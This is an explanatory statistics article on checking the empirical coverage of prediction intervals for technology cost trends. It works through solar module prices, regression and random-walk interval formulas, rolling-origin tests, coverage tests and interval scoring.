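# Empirical coverage of prediction intervals from fitted technology trends

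## What it means for a forecast interval to cover

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. Forecasters attach these intervals to technology trends, including the price of solar panels, the cost of sequencing a genome, and the performance of AI systems. The stated probability is calculated from assumptions about how the data behave, so forecasters need to check whether 90 percent of later values actually fall inside the intervals.

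Solar panel prices are an example where the outcome is already known. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) fitted a trend to the price of photovoltaic modules, which are the panels without installation. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. The paper plots its forecast as a shaded fan without listing limits for each year, but its formula and parameters give a median of about $0.50 for 2018 and a 90 percent interval from $0.23 to $1.08.

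The actual prices come from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), a table that reproduces an earlier edition of Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025). In that table, the inflation-adjusted price falls 41 percent, from $0.73 in 2013 to $0.43 in 2018. The 2013 price differs from the forecast's starting price of $0.82, partly because Our World in Data takes its figures from 2010 onward from benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. The fair comparison is therefore between ratios. A 41 percent fall from $0.82 gives about $0.48, which is well inside the interval.

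The interval in this example has a *nominal coverage* of 90 percent, the probability attached to it in advance. The *forecast origin* is the date at which someone makes the forecast, using only the data available by then. Here it is 2013, because the solar price data end that year, although the paper is dated 2015. The *lead time*, from the origin to the date forecast, is five years. The *training window* is the period of past data used for the fit, here 34 annual prices, which give 33 yearly changes. *Empirical coverage* is the share of realized values that fell inside their intervals, and estimating it takes many forecasts. If it is below the nominal coverage, the intervals have *under-coverage*, usually because they are too narrow.

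The 90 percent applies to each date separately. A fan on a chart is a row of intervals, one per year, and Chatfield (1998) warns in *Prediction Intervals* that the chance of at least one miss in the row is much larger than the chance of a miss at any single date. Ten independent intervals at 90 percent would produce at least one miss about 65 percent of the time, so a price that falls outside the fan in one year out of ten is not surprising.

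### Why the fit uses logarithms

When a price falls by a constant percentage each year, its graph in dollars is steep at first and then nearly flat. Its logarithm falls by the same amount every year, so the graph of the logarithm is a straight line. A fit in dollars would also give the early years almost all the weight. In Gapminder's table, a module cost $31.88 per watt in 1980, so a deviation of 15 percent (roughly the standard deviation that Farmer and Lafond estimated for the yearly changes) is nearly $5 in that year and 11 cents in 2013. On the logarithmic scale, the two deviations are the same size.

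Adding and subtracting the same number on the logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying and dividing the price in dollars by the same factor. For the 2018 solar price, the factor is about 2.17, which gives a range of $0.23 to $1.08. This range extends 27 cents below the median and 58 cents above it. Its upper limit is higher than the 2013 price, so the interval included the possibility that solar modules would get more expensive, even though the trend was a steady decline.

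Converting an interval from logarithms back to prices does not change its probability, as Chatfield points out. A price lies between two limits exactly when its logarithm lies between the logarithms of those limits, so a 90 percent interval on one scale is a 90 percent interval on the other. The middle of the logarithmic interval converts to the median price, which is lower than the average price because the long upper tail pulls the average up. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because it does not require an estimate of the variance.

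Over long lead times, the ratio between an interval's upper and lower limits becomes large. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90 percent prediction interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for annual solar power supply in 2050, with a median of about 85. The upper limit is 16 times the lower one, which looks very wide on a linear axis, but the median differs from each limit by a factor of only three to five.

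### Three ranges that look alike on a chart

Charts of technology trends often have error bars or a shaded band, and the label may not make clear what they show. At least three different ranges go by similar names, and Chatfield notes that some authors use "confidence interval" for what he calls a prediction interval. An invented series can show how much the three ranges differ.

Suppose a device's cost is recorded every year for 20 years. Each figure is an average of quotations from a few sellers, with a standard error of 3 percent. The logarithm of the cost falls by 0.10 a year along a straight line, which is at $100 in year 20 and reaches $61 when extended to year 25. The recorded costs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 12 percent. Suppose also that the scatter is independent from year to year and normally distributed. The data then support the following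 90 percent ranges. The last column gives the share of year 25 costs that would fall within a band of that relative width around $61.

| Range | Unknown quantity | 90 percent limits | Later costs inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The true cost in year 20 | $95 to $105 | About a quarter |
| Confidence interval | The slope, and with it the position of the line | A fall of 8.8 to 10.2 percent a year; the line at $53 to $69 in year 25 | About six in ten |
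| Prediction interval | The cost someone will record in year 25 | $48 to $77 | Nine in ten |

Measurement error is error in estimating a cost that the device already had. Asking more sellers would shrink it, and nothing that happens in year 25 affects whether the estimate was right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws error bars of this kind around each model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

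A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an estimated quantity, here the slope. No one ever observes the slope itself. The observation in year 25 is a single cost, which will fall some distance from the line even if the forecaster has the line exactly right. According to course notes from McGill University, the confidence interval and the prediction interval have the same central forecast, but the prediction interval is wider because it adds the new observation's own error to the uncertainty about the line.

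More data make the difference between the two intervals larger. With centuries of records from the invented series, the confidence interval would shrink almost to nothing, while the prediction interval could never become narrower than about $50 to $74, because the yearly scatter remains. Anyone who tested the confidence interval against later costs would then find nearly all of them outside it and wrongly conclude that an excellent estimate of the trend was a bad one. Later costs should be used to test only the prediction interval, because the confidence interval isn't meant to contain them.

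A prediction interval also has to account for more than a confidence interval does. An estimated slope averages over many observations, which tends to reduce the effect of non-normal errors, but a single future value gets no such averaging. For that reason, as University of Texas' *Using Statistics* explains, prediction intervals are less robust to non-normal errors. Some other problems matter more than non-normality. The freerangestats.info blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a forecast, ending with doubt about whether the model was right for the past and whether it will remain right. A prediction interval should account for all five, whereas a confidence interval usually accounts only for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. The $48 to $77 interval above doesn't account for all five, because it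 assumes the straight-line trend will continue.

### A single outcome, and the price of width

The 2018 solar price fell within its 90 percent interval. It was also close enough to the median to fall within an interval with a nominal coverage of 10 percent, from about 47 to 53 cents. Because both intervals contain the price, we can't determine from this one observation whether either nominal coverage was correct.

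A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecasting method's coverage. If two methods both label their intervals 90 percent, but one has a true coverage of 90 percent and the other 60 percent, a hit (an outcome inside the interval) is 1.5 times as likely under the good method as under the bad one. Someone who began undecided between them would end up 60 percent confident in the good one. A miss is more informative, because it is four times as likely under the bad method. But the good method also misses one time in ten, and a critic who cites a famous failed forecast has probably picked it because it failed.

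Coverage has to be judged together with interval width, because intervals can contain the outcome every time and still be too wide to be useful. A forecast that solar modules would cost between a hundredth of a cent and $1,000 per watt in 2018 was certain to be correct, but useless. Requiring coverage of exactly 90 percent does not solve the problem. A forecaster could issue that range nine times out of ten and an impossible one, such as a negative price, the tenth time, and achieve 90 percent empirical coverage without knowing anything about solar modules. Among methods that cover as often as they should, the one with narrower intervals is more informative.

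Whether an interval is too wide depends on what the user needs to rule out. The solar forecast by Wagenvoort and colleagues spans a factor of 16, but its lower limit is about a fifth of the useful energy the world consumes today, which is useful to know for anyone planning on solar power staying marginal. Chatfield is less comfortable with very wide ranges, however, and observes that realistic 95 percent intervals can become so wide that they show little except how uncertain the future is. The econometrician Clive Granger had suggested 50 percent intervals, which depend less on rare extreme errors, but Chatfield thought it undesirable to give people a range that fails half the time. He settled on 90 percent, or perhaps 80, as a compromise.

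Narrow intervals can be just as misleading. Chatfield describes a case in which two models fitted the same series plausibly, but one produced much wider prediction intervals than the other. The series then rose sharply, and the central forecasts were generally poor. The wide intervals were more realistic, although an analyst might have taken their width as a sign of failure. The models differed in whether they treated the series as stationary, meaning that it keeps returning to a stable pattern after a disturbance.

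### Temporary and permanent deviations

Technology forecasters can choose between two models. A *trend regression* fits a straight line to the logarithm of a measure, such as price, against time and treats each deviation from the line as temporary and independent of the others. If a shortage makes modules expensive this year, next year's forecast still returns to the line. In a *random walk with drift*, the logarithm changes each period by a constant amount, the drift, plus a permanent random shock. Next year's forecast therefore starts from this year's price, even if a shortage raised it.

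Solar prices give an example where the random walk and the straight line produce very different forecasts. In Gapminder's table, the price stayed above $4 per watt between 2004 and 2008, whereas a steady decline of 10 percent a year would have cut it by about a third. The 2008 price was $4.15, from which a forecaster using the random walk would have predicted about $3.76 for 2009. One who extended a straight line from the 2004 price would have expected the price to return to that line at once, and predicted about $2.49. The actual price was $2.78, closer to the straight-line forecast. One episode can't show which method is better in general, though, and Farmer and Lafond report that across their technologies the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

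The difference between intervals from a trend regression and a random walk grows with lead time. In a trend regression, this year's shock has no effect on the price ten years from now, so the interval widens only because a small error in the slope matters more the further the line extends. In a random walk, every shock between the forecast origin and the target date affects the outcome, so the interval would widen even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond used a version of the random walk in which a shock in one year also carries over in part to the next. Under that model, the 90 percent interval for solar modules at a lead time of five years runs from the median divided by 2.2 to the median times 2.2. At seventeen years, in 2030, the factor is about 5.5.

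## Calculating intervals from a regression line and from a random walk with drift

On the logarithmic scale, a trend regression and a random walk with drift both produce intervals equal to a central forecast plus or minus a multiplier times a standard error. The multiplier depends on the nominal coverage and the amount of data. The standard error depends on the model, because deviations from the trend are temporary in the regression, while shocks in the random walk permanently shift future prices.

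### The regression interval

In a trend regression, x is the date and y is the logarithm of the price. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the interval for a new observation at date x as

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here ŷ is the height of the fitted line at date x, and n is the number of observations. The residual standard deviation, s, measures how far the observations typically lie from the line. To calculate it, the forecaster squares each observation's distance from the line, adds up the squares, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. Dividing by n would make s too small, because the fitted line lies closer to the data than the true line does.

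Each term under the square root is a source of error, measured in units of s²:

- The 1 is the scatter of the new observation around the line.
- The 1/n is the error in the line's height at the middle of the data.
- The last term is the error in the slope. In it, x̄ is the average date, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of all the dates from that average. A slightly wrong slope does no harm at the average date and more harm further away, as when a plank tilts around its centre. For yearly data, Sxx is n(n² − 1)/12, so doubling the length of the record cuts this term to about an eighth at any given distance from the average date.

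The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the forecaster knew the true scatter, a 90 percent interval would need a multiplier of 1.645. But s is an estimate, and the interval is too narrow whenever s comes out too low. Using t, which is larger than 1.645, makes up for this on average. Its value depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n − 2 here because fitting the line means estimating both its height and its slope. For a 90 percent interval, t is 1.73 with 20 observations and 2.13 with six.

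For the invented device with 20 years of costs, the average date is year 10.5 and Sxx is 665. Year 25 is 14.5 years from the average, so the slope term is 14.5²/665, or 0.316. Adding 1 and 1/20 gives 1.366, whose square root is 1.169. Multiplying by the scatter of 0.12 and by 1.734 gives 0.243 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.275 in dollars. Dividing and multiplying the $61 forecast by that factor gives the prediction interval, $48 to $77. Without the added 1, the same calculation gives the confidence interval for the line, $53 to $69.

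Some introductory treatments keep only the 1 and use the normal multiplier. In lecture slides for *STAT 520*, Hitchcock forecasts an average temperature of 68.3 degrees in Dubuque for June 1976, with a noise standard deviation of 3.7, and gives a 95 percent interval of 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7. He then warns that this would be correct only if the forecaster knew the trend's parameters exactly. For the invented device, the same shortcut gives a 90 percent interval of $50 to $74 in year 25 and the same relative width in every later year.

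### The random-walk interval

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the price in year t is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the drift and nₜ is that year's shock. Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility.

The forecaster calculates m yearly changes in log price from m + 1 prices and estimates the drift by their average. The intermediate prices cancel in the sum, so this average is the last log price minus the first, divided by m. The forecaster estimates the volatility by the standard deviation of the changes, calculated with m − 1 as the divisor.

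The central forecast at a lead time of τ years is the latest logarithm plus τ times the estimated drift, μ̂. The actual outcome will be the latest logarithm plus τ times the true drift, plus all the shocks that arrive in between. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks

Each future shock has variance K², and the shocks are independent, so their sum has variance τK².

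The rest comes from estimating the drift. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m. The mistake depends only on past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The ratio of the drift part of the variance to the shock part is τ/m. With 20 yearly changes, the drift part adds 5 percent to the variance of a one-year forecast, but at a lead time of 20 years it is as large as the shock part.

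The forecaster has to replace K with its estimate, K̂. Dividing the error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) gives a *normalized error*, which is the error relative to its predicted size. If the assumptions hold, the normalized error follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of changes because the drift uses up one estimate. The prediction interval is therefore

latest logarithm + τμ̂ ± t × K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m)

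The distribution of the normalized error doesn't depend on the technology's drift, its volatility, or the lead time. A five-year error for transistors can therefore be compared with a one-year error for beer, which let Farmer and Lafond pool errors from 53 technologies that each had too little data to test alone.

### A forecast from five yearly changes

Suppose a product costs $100 today, and its last five yearly changes in log cost have an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond estimated these values for solar modules, though from 33 changes. The median forecast for five years ahead is about $61.

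With m = 5 and τ = 5, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/5 = 10. Multiplying its square root, 3.162, by 0.15 gives a standard error of 0.474. The multiplier for a 90 percent interval with four degrees of freedom is 2.132, so the half-width is 1.011 in logs. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by e^1.011, or about 2.75, gives an interval from $22 to $167.

A forecaster who ignored the drift error and used the normal multiplier would calculate 1.645 × 0.15 × √5 = 0.552. The factor would be 1.74 and the interval $35 to $105. The following table shows how much each correction contributes.

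| Errors included | Normal multiplier (1.645) | Student t multiplier (2.132) |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 1.74 | 2.04 |
| Future shocks and estimated drift | 2.18 | 2.75 |

At a lead time equal to the training window, including the drift error doubles the variance and so widens the interval by 41 percent on the logarithmic scale. The t multiplier widens it by another 30 percent, because five changes give only a rough estimate of volatility. If the true volatility is 0.15, the estimate from five changes will lie between 0.06 and 0.23 nine times in ten. A forecaster who got 0.06 could not tell from those changes that the estimate was too low.

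Chatfield considers the choice between t and normal multipliers unimportant except in series shorter than about 20 observations. He thinks that errors in the estimated parameters usually matter less than doubts about the model, although they can be non-trivial in samples below about 50. The two corrections make little difference for solar modules with their full 33 changes, where the complete formula gives a factor of 1.84 at five years and the shortcut again gives 1.74. (The factor of 2.2 quoted earlier for solar modules is larger because it also includes the partial carry-over of shocks from one year to the next.) With five changes, though, leaving out the corrections cuts the width of the interval on the logarithmic scale almost in half.

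### How the two intervals widen with lead time

The models are easiest to compare on the same data. A random walk fitted to the invented device's 20 costs uses the 19 yearly changes. Each change contains two deviations from the line, this year's and last year's, so its variance is twice that of a single deviation, and its standard deviation is about 0.17 instead of 0.12. Both models have 18 degrees of freedom, so they use the same multiplier, and the intervals differ in width only because their standard errors differ. The table gives the factor by which the limits of each 90 percent interval differ from the median.

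| Lead time | Trend regression | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 5 years | 1.28 | 2.10 |
| 10 years | 1.30 | 3.16 |
| 20 years | 1.38 | 6.6 |

The two models give intervals of nearly the same width one year ahead. At 20 years, the upper limit is 1.38 times the median cost for the regression and more than six times the median for the random walk.

Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when forecasters must estimate the parameters, the forecast variance grows with the square of the lead time for both the regression line and the random walk with drift. At long lead times, error in the estimated slope or drift outweighs all other sources of error, so both intervals widen in proportion to lead time on the logarithmic scale.

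The intervals still differ in width. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, calculated that if the training window stays the same length as the lead time increases, the ratio of the random-walk variance to the regression variance approaches a limit proportional to the square of the number of observations. For the invented device, the random-walk interval eventually becomes about eight times as wide as the regression interval on the logarithmic scale. This is because the regression treats all 20 costs as separate readings of one fixed line, so it estimates the slope precisely. In a random walk, the costs between the first and last don't help to estimate the drift, because the total change already includes every shock.

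### What speaks for each model

The choice depends partly on what causes the deviations. A new manufacturing process that cuts costs will keep them lower next year. But a shortage ends when new factories open, and an error in recording one year's price has no effect on the next year's true price. Most technologies have both permanent and temporary deviations.

The main argument for the random walk is that it starts from the latest price. If the rate of progress changed ten years ago, a straight line through the whole record may be far from today's price, and its forecast for next year will be wrong by the same distance. Clements and Hendry note that, as the forecast origin moves forward, forecasts from a model with permanent shocks are more robust to such breaks. This probably helps explain why the random walk is more accurate on average in Farmer and Lafond's data.

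The main argument for the regression is that it estimates the slope from the whole record. A random walk's estimated drift depends only on the first and last prices, so one unusual year at either end changes the entire forecast. The random walk also carries a temporary disturbance forward, as it did with the solar module price of 2008.

Clements and Hendry calculated how much choosing the wrong model increases the average squared error of the central forecast. If the forecaster knows the true parameters and deviations from the trend are really temporary, using a random walk doubles the average squared error at every lead time, because the forecast carries forward the last observed year's deviation and also misses the deviation in the year being forecast.

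When the parameters are estimated, the error added by choosing the wrong model depends on lead time. When their set-up is applied to 20 yearly observations, wrongly using the random walk gives an average squared error about 1.7 times that of the correct model one year ahead, and 2.7 times at 20 years. Wrongly using the regression gives about 3.2 times the correct model's error one year ahead, but only 1.2 times at 20 years. The two mistakes increase the error by about the same factor at a lead time of three years. On this measure, the random walk is therefore safer for the next year or two, and the regression is safer for distant dates.

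That comparison concerns only the central forecast. For the interval, the regression is the riskier choice, because its intervals are too narrow if the data follow a random walk, whereas a random walk model gives intervals that are too wide if deviations from the trend are temporary. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the interval therefore has a reason to prefer the random walk even at long lead times.

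Results on real data can be similarly mixed. Clements and Hendry moved the forecast origin through a record of British national income from 1870 to 1993, starting with 50 years of data and refitting the models each year. The simple trend regression was the least accurate of four models at lead times up to 50 years. The trend models did better at longer lead times, but these had few forecasts, with only one at 70 years.

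### Why short series cannot settle the choice

Unit-root tests are meant to distinguish permanent shocks from temporary ones. Suppose a fraction ρ of each deviation from the trend line carries over to the next year. When ρ is 0, deviations are independent, as in a trend regression. When ρ is 1, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk. Statisticians call this case a *unit root*, and the test checks whether the data are inconsistent with it.

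Values of ρ close to 1 are hard to distinguish from 1. If ρ is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining deviation fades each year, and half of the original deviation is left after six or seven years. A record of 15 or 20 years, typical of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, covers only two or three half-lives. Over such a short period, a slow return to the trend looks much like no return, especially since the forecaster also has to estimate the trend line from the same prices. Farmer and Lafond concluded that most of their series were much too short for unit-root tests to be effective. A test's failure to reject the random walk on 15 observations is therefore weak evidence for it.

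The correct model does not always give the most accurate forecasts in small samples. In simulations by Clements and Hendry where deviations from a straight line carried over from one year to the next at a rate of 0.9, the random walk forecast better than the correct model with fewer than 50 observations, because it has one parameter to estimate instead of three. When most of each shock to a random walk reversed in the following year, the trend regression forecast better than the correct model in samples of fewer than 100 observations.

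In *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (1999), Diebold and Kilian compared a forecaster who always works with changes, one who never does, and one who lets a unit-root test decide. Testing first routinely improved accuracy over always using changes. Clements and Hendry accept this result but add that it may not hold when the series has structural breaks. The result also concerns average accuracy over many simulated series, so someone with a single record of 15 prices still can't tell whether the test chose correctly.

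The choice between a regression line and a random walk with drift matters most for long lead times, where the data give the least guidance on which to use. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, found that changing a statistician's prior assumptions could have little effect on the estimates from past data but a large effect on the predictions. For a forecast ten or twenty years ahead from a short series, it is more honest to show both intervals, so that readers can check whether the choice of model would change their decision.

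### Observations at irregular dates

Many technology records have gaps, or several observations in one year and none in the next. The regression formula still applies, because x̄ and Sxx use the actual dates, but the random-walk formula needs adjusting because it assumes one change per year.

The natural extension is to let shocks accumulate steadily, so that a change over g years has an average of μg and a variance of K²g. The best estimate of the drift is still the last logarithm minus the first, but now divided by the number of years between them, L, instead of by the number of changes. Its variance is K²/L. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

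variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/L)

where τ is measured in years from the last observation, which may be earlier than the forecast origin.

The volatility estimate, K̂, needs a matching adjustment. For each change, the forecaster subtracts the estimated drift over that gap, squares the result and divides by the length of the gap. The forecaster then adds up these values, divides by m − 1 and takes the square root to get K̂. The t distribution still has m − 1 degrees of freedom. When every gap is one year, L equals m and the formulas reduce to the original ones.

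A longer record therefore improves the estimate of the drift, while more frequent prices improve only the estimate of volatility. In the five-year example, the factor was 2.75. Quarterly prices over the same five years would give 20 changes and reduce the factor to 2.27 if K̂ were still 0.15 a year. Adding even more prices within those five years could not bring it below 2.18, because the drift estimate would be no better. Six prices spread over ten years would give 2.40. Counting the 20 quarterly changes as if they were 20 years of data would make the interval much too narrow.

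Measurement error also matters more when observations are closely spaced. Suppose each recorded price has a standard error of 3 percent and two prices are a month apart. With a true volatility of 0.15 a year, the real change over the month has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percent, and the errors in the two prices add a spurious change with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percent. The volatility estimated from such pairs would be about 0.21 instead of 0.15. Closely spaced prices are a problem for the regression because their deviations from the line are rarely independent. A shortage that raises the price in March will usually still be raising it in April.

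## Running a coverage test and reading the result

A *rolling-origin test* recreates forecasts that someone could have made in the past. The tester picks an early date as the forecast origin, fits the model to the data available then, calculates a prediction interval and checks whether the later value fell inside it. The tester then moves the origin forward and repeats these steps to build a set of forecasts with known outcomes.

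1. Before calculating anything, write down the measure, the model, the nominal coverage, the lead times and the series to include.
2. Choose the training window. An expanding window always starts at the first observation, so it gets longer with each origin. A fixed-length window drops its oldest observation whenever it gains a new one.
3. At each origin, refit the whole model using only the data available on that date. This includes the volatility as well as the drift.
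4. For each forecast, record the width of the interval and whether the outcome was a hit, a miss above the interval or a miss below it.
5. Calculate the results for each lead time separately before pooling them.

The last step matters because most of the forecasts have short lead times. A series of 16 yearly costs, with a training window of five yearly changes, allows ten forecasts at a lead time of one year, six at five years and only one at ten years. A pooled average would mostly reflect coverage at short lead times, even if the user wanted to know about ten-year forecasts.

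The choice of window depends on how the forecaster will use the method. If the real forecast will use the last five years of data, a test with 20-year windows tests a different method. Expanding windows use more data to estimate the drift and volatility, but the early forecasts in the test then have much shorter training records than the late ones. Fixed windows keep the record length constant, and their estimates adjust sooner after a change in the trend but are noisier.

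### Ten origins worked through

This example uses an invented series of 16 yearly costs. The table below gives the changes in the logarithm of cost, multiplied by 100, so one unit is about 1 percent. The first five changes are −12, −5, −14, −8 and −11. The model is a random walk with drift, the nominal coverage is 80 percent, the lead time is one year and the training window is the latest five changes.

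At the first origin, year 5, the average change is −10 and the standard deviation is 3.54. The t multiplier for an 80 percent interval with four degrees of freedom is 1.533, and the allowance for error in the drift is √(1 + 1/5), or 1.095. Multiplying the standard deviation by these two numbers gives a half-width of 5.9, so the interval for the next change runs from −15.9 to −4.1. The actual change was −9, which is inside the interval and so counts as a hit. At the next origin, the −9 replaces the −12 in the window, and the same steps give the next interval.

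| Origin | 80 percent interval | Actual change | Result | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | −15.9 to −4.1 | −9 | Hit | 11.9 |
| Year 6 | −15.0 to −3.8 | −13 | Hit | 11.3 |
| Year 7 | −15.3 to −6.7 | −4 | Miss above | 8.6 |
| Year 8 | −14.7 to −3.3 | +2 | Miss above | 11.4 |
| Year 9 | −17.1 to 3.1 | −1 | Hit | 20.3 |
| Year 10 | −15.1 to 5.1 | −7 | Hit | 20.3 |
| Year 11 | −14.3 to 5.1 | −10 | Hit | 19.4 |
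| Year 12 | −12.0 to 4.0 | −8 | Hit | 15.9 |
| Year 13 | −13.3 to 3.7 | −15 | Miss below | 17.0 |
| Year 14 | −16.7 to 0.3 | −9 | Hit | 17.0 |

(The widths come from unrounded limits.)

Seven of the ten outcomes are hits, so the empirical coverage is 70 percent. Two outcomes fall above their intervals and one falls below, whereas a correct method would produce one of each on average. The mean width is 15.3, so a typical interval extends about 8 percent on either side of the central forecast.

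The misses above the interval are years in which the cost fell more slowly than the interval allowed, or rose. For a measure that increases with progress, such as a benchmark score, a miss above would mean unexpectedly fast progress. The first miss above came when the interval was narrowest. It was narrow because the five preceding changes happened to be similar, which gave a low estimate of volatility. Two years later the interval was more than twice as wide.

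### Testing the number and order of misses

Seventy percent is below 80, but ten forecasts could easily give that result by chance. The standard test of the miss rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Its hypothesis is that the true probability of a miss equals α, which is one minus the nominal coverage. With x misses in n forecasts, and an observed miss rate of p = x/n, the test statistic is

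LR = −2 ln[ αˣ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence if the true miss rate is α, and the denominator is its probability if the true miss rate equals the observed rate. The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals α and grows as it moves away from α in either direction, so the test can also reject intervals that are too wide. In a large sample, a value above 3.84 rejects the hypothesis that the true miss rate is α at the 5 percent level.

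For the invented series, α is 0.2, p is 0.3 and the statistic is 0.56, far below the threshold of 3.84. Thirty misses in 100 independent forecasts would have given 5.63 and a rejection. However, the threshold is unreliable with only ten forecasts. Ten hits out of ten would give 4.46 and reject the method, yet a correct 80 percent method produces ten straight hits about 11 percent of the time. Calculating the probabilities directly from the binomial distribution is better for such a small sample. By that calculation, a correct method would miss three or more times in ten about 32 percent of the time.

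Kupiec's test does not depend on the order of the misses. Suppose a method issues forty 80 percent intervals and its only eight misses come in a row. Its coverage is exactly 80 percent, so it passes the test, even though anyone who saw the first few misses could have predicted that the next interval would probably fail too. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, gives the general principle that the errors of an optimal forecast can't be predicted. For intervals, this principle applies to the sequence of hits and misses.

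Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most earlier work checked only the overall rate, and he developed tests that take account of order. The hypothesis of his independence test is that a miss is equally likely after a miss and after a hit. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, sets out the calculation. (Pajhede, like much of the literature on financial risk, uses "hit" for a loss beyond the forecast limit, which is a miss in the terms used here.) The tester counts the hits and misses that follow a hit, n₀₀ and n₀₁, and the hits and misses that follow a miss, n₁₀ and n₁₁. From these come the miss rate after a hit, p₀, the miss rate after a miss, p₁, and the rate for all the pairs together, p. The statistic is

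LR = −2 ln[ (1 − p)ⁿ⁰⁰⁺ⁿ¹⁰ pⁿ⁰¹⁺ⁿ¹¹ / ((1 − p₀)ⁿ⁰⁰ p₀ⁿ⁰¹ (1 − p₁)ⁿ¹⁰ p₁ⁿ¹¹) ]

and the threshold is again 3.84. If the eight consecutive misses come somewhere in the middle of the forty forecasts, seven of the eight forecasts that follow a miss are also misses, against one of the 31 that follow a hit. The statistic is 24.7, while Kupiec's statistic for the same forecasts is zero.

In the ten-origin table, one of the three forecasts that follow a miss is a miss, and so are two of the six that follow a hit. Both rates are one in three, so the statistic is exactly zero, even though the misses at years 7 and 8 look like a cluster.

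The null hypothesis of Christoffersen's joint test is that both miss rates equal α. Its statistic is approximately the sum of the other two tests' statistics, and its threshold is 5.99. A rejection could come from the number of misses, their order or both, so the tester should also report the separate results.

The independence test compares each forecast only with the one before it, so it can miss slower patterns, such as a miss that makes another more likely several periods later. Pajhede extends it by checking whether any of the previous k forecasts was a miss. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) instead divides the sequence into blocks and tests whether the number of misses per block follows the binomial distribution that independence implies.

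The other limit is that independence is the right hypothesis only for forecasts one period ahead. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues note in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018) that when forecasts are made h periods ahead, the errors of even an optimal forecast can depend on each other up to h − 1 periods apart. Five-year forecasts made in consecutive years share four years of shocks, so they often miss together even when the intervals are correct.

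Passing either test is also weak evidence in small samples. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 daily forecasts of the loss that a bank should exceed on one day in a hundred. Six of seven wrong models each passed the joint test at least 40 percent of the time.

### Scoring width and misses together

A coverage figure gives a miss by a hair the same weight as a miss by a factor of ten, and it leaves out width. The *interval score*, also called the Winkler score, combines all of these:

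score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, if it is a miss

Lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds ten to the score. *Evaluating a prediction interval*, an online tutorial, gives the example of an 80 percent interval from 744.54 to 773.22. Any outcome inside it scores 28.68, the width of the interval. An outcome of 741.84 falls 2.70 below the interval, which adds 27 and nearly doubles the score to 55.68.

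The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the limits they actually believe. If a forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount, the width always grows by that amount, and the penalty shrinks by 2/α times that amount whenever the outcome is above the limit. These two changes balance on average when outcomes fall above the limit with probability α/2, which is the share that an interval with equal tails should leave on that side. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

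Two methods have the same coverage on the invented cost series but different scores. Both use the same model and the same ten origins, but one fits the model to a five-year window and the other to an expanding window.

| | Five-year window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Misses above and below | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Mean width | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| Mean penalty for misses | 9.7 | 8.1 |
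| Mean interval score | 25.0 | 21.0 |

The two methods miss in the same three years, so they have the same coverage. The expanding window has the lower score because its intervals are narrower on average and the missed values fall outside them by a smaller total distance. At the last origin it uses 14 changes instead of five, which reduces both the t multiplier and the allowance for error in the drift.

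A four-point difference over ten forecasts is not a firm result. A single outcome, the 2 percent rise after year 8, contributes 6.0 of the expanding window's score of 21.0, and a lasting change in the trend could have favoured the shorter window. When costs fall by a large factor, the scores should be calculated on the logarithmic scale, like the fit.

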